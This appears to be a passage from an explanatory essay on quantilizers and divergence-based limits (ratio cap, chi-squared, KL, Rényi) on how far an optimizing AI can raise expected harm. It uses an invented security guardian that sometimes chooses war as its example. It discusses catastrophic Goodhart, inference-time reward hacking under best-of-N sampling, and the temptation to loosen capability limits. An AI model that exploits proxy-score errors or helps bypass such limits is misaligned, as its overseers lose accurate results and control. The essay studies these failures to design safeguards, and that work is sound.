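Another agent with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can go to war about 57% of the time, which is about 5,700 times as often as the officials do. War adds 0.57 × ln(5,700), or about 5 nats, to the divergence, and the reduced probability of everything else subtracts about 0.4.

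The *chi-squared divergence*, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, is

χ² = Σ P(a) × (Q(a)/P(a) − 1)²

For the quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1 = 99. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an agent's expected cost exceeds the officials' by at most the square root of χ² times the variance of the officials' costs. Their standard deviation is about 100,000 units, so an agent with the same χ² has a limit of about 1,100 + 9.95 × 100,000, or 1.0 million units, which it can reach.

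The last column of the table makes war ten times as rare and ten times as costly, which leaves the officials' average unchanged.

| Limit | Highest chance of war | Highest expected cost | The same, with rarer and costlier wars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratio cap of 100 | 1% | 0.11 million | 0.11 million |
| χ² of 99 | 10% | 1.0 million | 3.1 million |
| KL of 4.6 nats | 57% | 5.7 million | 46 million |

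The ratio cap is the only one of the three whose protection doesn't weaken as the harm is concentrated in rarer, larger events. It requires only a finite average cost. The chi-squared limit also requires a finite variance, which a power law has only if its tail index is above 2.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that puts all three limits on one scale. The Rényi divergence of order α is

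ln(Σ P(a) × (Q(a)/P(a))^α)/(α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, it is 4.6 at every order.

By Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit of order α bounds the expected cost if cost raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average. If costs follow a power law, the tail index must be above 2 for order 2, above 1.1 for order 11 and above 1 for the ratio cap. Clauset's fit to wars has an index of about 0.53, so none of these limits gives a finite bound there unless the death toll has a maximum.

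Deo addresses a similar problem in finance, where a bank wants to know the worst-case loss over all distributions close to its own model. When losses are heavy-tailed, using a chi-squared limit to define closeness lets that loss grow as a higher power of the model's own tail risk. Deo instead uses a penalty that grows faster than any power of the probability ratio between a distribution and the model, and fits the model's tail to the largest observed losses. This excludes the heavier tails without a hard cap on the ratio, but it still requires a good estimate of the tail.

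The ratio cap also limits good actions. If officials think of an excellent plan once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can use it at most 1% of the time, even if every other plan is much worse. An agent with the same KL divergence can use it 57% of the time. For a system that writes poems, the looser KL limit is probably the better choice.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues call the failure of KL limits under heavy-tailed errors *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their proof, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for a constant c. The average rises by at least about c, because values above t now occur with probability c/t. As t grows, the KL divergence falls toward zero.

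For example, let the errors follow a power law that starts at 1 with a tail index of 1.5, so that their average is 3, and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, the agent exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, which adds about 30 to the average error and gives a KL divergence of about 0.05 nats. With t = 1 million, the agent exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 tries. The average error still rises by about 30, but the KL divergence is about 0.00008 nats. The second agent makes errors above the threshold 10,000 times as likely as they are under the power law, so a ratio cap of 100 would forbid it.

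However, a ratio cap doesn't make heavy-tailed errors harmless. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. They assume that an action's score is its true value plus an independent error. If the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, the expected true value of the chosen actions returns to the average of the base distribution as the threshold rises. If the errors have very thin tails and true value has no upper limit, it instead grows without limit.

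A small example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose half of the officials' plans are worth 1 unit and half are worth −1, and the errors follow either the same power law as before or a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| q | True value, power-law errors | True value, bell-curve errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.997 |
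| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

With power-law errors, the quantilizer does best when it discards only about 40% of plans. At q = 0.01, nearly all of its apparent advantage over the officials is error, even though its proxy scores are higher than at larger values of q.

In this example the errors are unrelated to harm, so at worst optimization achieves nothing. In security work, a plan's score may be too high because it leaves out the people the plan kills. The quantilizer can then do much worse than the officials, and only the cost bound limits how much worse.

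Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open models that rate chatbot answers produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written strings with one of them. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so this was not a case of catastrophic Goodhart.

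Light tails don't fully explain why current chatbots work, though. Earlier research found that optimizing hard against small scoring models makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect errors and quality are related.

A 2026 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues replaces the KL penalty with Rényi penalties. They prove that these keep the reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, and in their experiments higher-order penalties kept the proxy score closer to the true reward than KL did. But the class excludes all power laws, because every power of a quantity in it has a finite average. The results therefore cover errors with moderately heavy tails, but not costs distributed like war deaths.

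Another remedy is to cap the score. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that a stock-trading system with capped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same. For a quantilizer, a cap has the same effect as raising q. If the top 10% of measures all reach the maximum score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that shares ties proportionally will sample from all of them, as it would with q = 0.1.

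### Best-of-N sampling in language models

Best-of-100 sampling has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and isn't much safer in the worst case. If harsher measures always score better, drawing 100 of the invented officials' decisions and taking the highest-scoring one has an expected cost of about 108,600 units, compared with 109,900 for the quantilizer. Some newer variants draw a random number of answers, and their ratio cap is the average number drawn.

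Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how well any method can do with an imperfect scoring model. Their limit depends on the scoring model's average squared error on ordinary answers, and on *coverage*, a number equal to 1 + χ² for the ideal way of answering. They prove that every method can fall short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(coverage × average squared error)

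If the scoring model is typically wrong by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale and coverage is 100, no method can guarantee a result within 0.25 of the ideal.

Best-of-N can match this limit under strict conditions if N is just right, but it gets worse when N is too large. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that uses a chi-squared penalty and doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's kept rising or leveled off.

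Their method works well for chatbots, where scores have a known maximum and developers can measure the squared error. For the invented officials, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1.0 million units, the square root of 100 times the average squared cost. This is nine times the ratio cap's bound. Squaring the costs also makes the estimate depend even more on the largest wars.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who sees quality improve between N = 2 and N = 8 therefore can't tell whether it will be better or worse at N = 64.

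### Whether q is a dangerous knob

Halving q at most doubles the expected cost of a single decision, because the quantilizer keeps only actions it was already keeping and takes each of them at most twice as often. The sudden failure that critics expect after lowering q has seemed to improve performance therefore can't come from the expected cost of a single decision, although the expected cost of a series of linked decisions can rise suddenly. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 11,008 units to the invented officials' cost bound, so it is worth doing only if the average score rises by more than that.

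What a user sees can still change suddenly. Suppose the score ranks wars first and routine measures next, and a security chief halves q after every 100 decisions without a war. The chance of war per decision is 0.1% at q = 0.1, 0.2% at q = 0.05 and 0.4% at q = 0.025. The chief has about an even chance of avoiding war through all 300 decisions, and would see scores improve with each halving. Meanwhile, the expected cost per decision rises from about 10,000 units to about 40,000.

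*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some support for a good middle setting. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. However, the paper's model assumes that simple or random behaviour is harmless. The officials sometimes start wars, so even q = 1 isn't harmless for a guardian.

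A reader of Gillen's post worries that people will always be tempted to let the system optimize a little more, and will notice the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen replies that people should be less tempted to change a q derived from measured accuracy than one set by hand, but accepts that a limit on capability will still tempt people to bypass it.

A government could reduce the temptation to lower q by agreeing, before it needs the guardian, on how much reduction in risk would justify doing so. If a pandemic would do 10 million units of harm, the government might require anyone who wants to lower q from 0.1 to 0.05 to show that this will reduce the chance of a pandemic by at least another 0.11 percentage points. That threshold is based on an estimate of 1,100.8 units for the officials' expected cost. If the estimate is nine times too low, the threshold should be about 1 percentage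 point.
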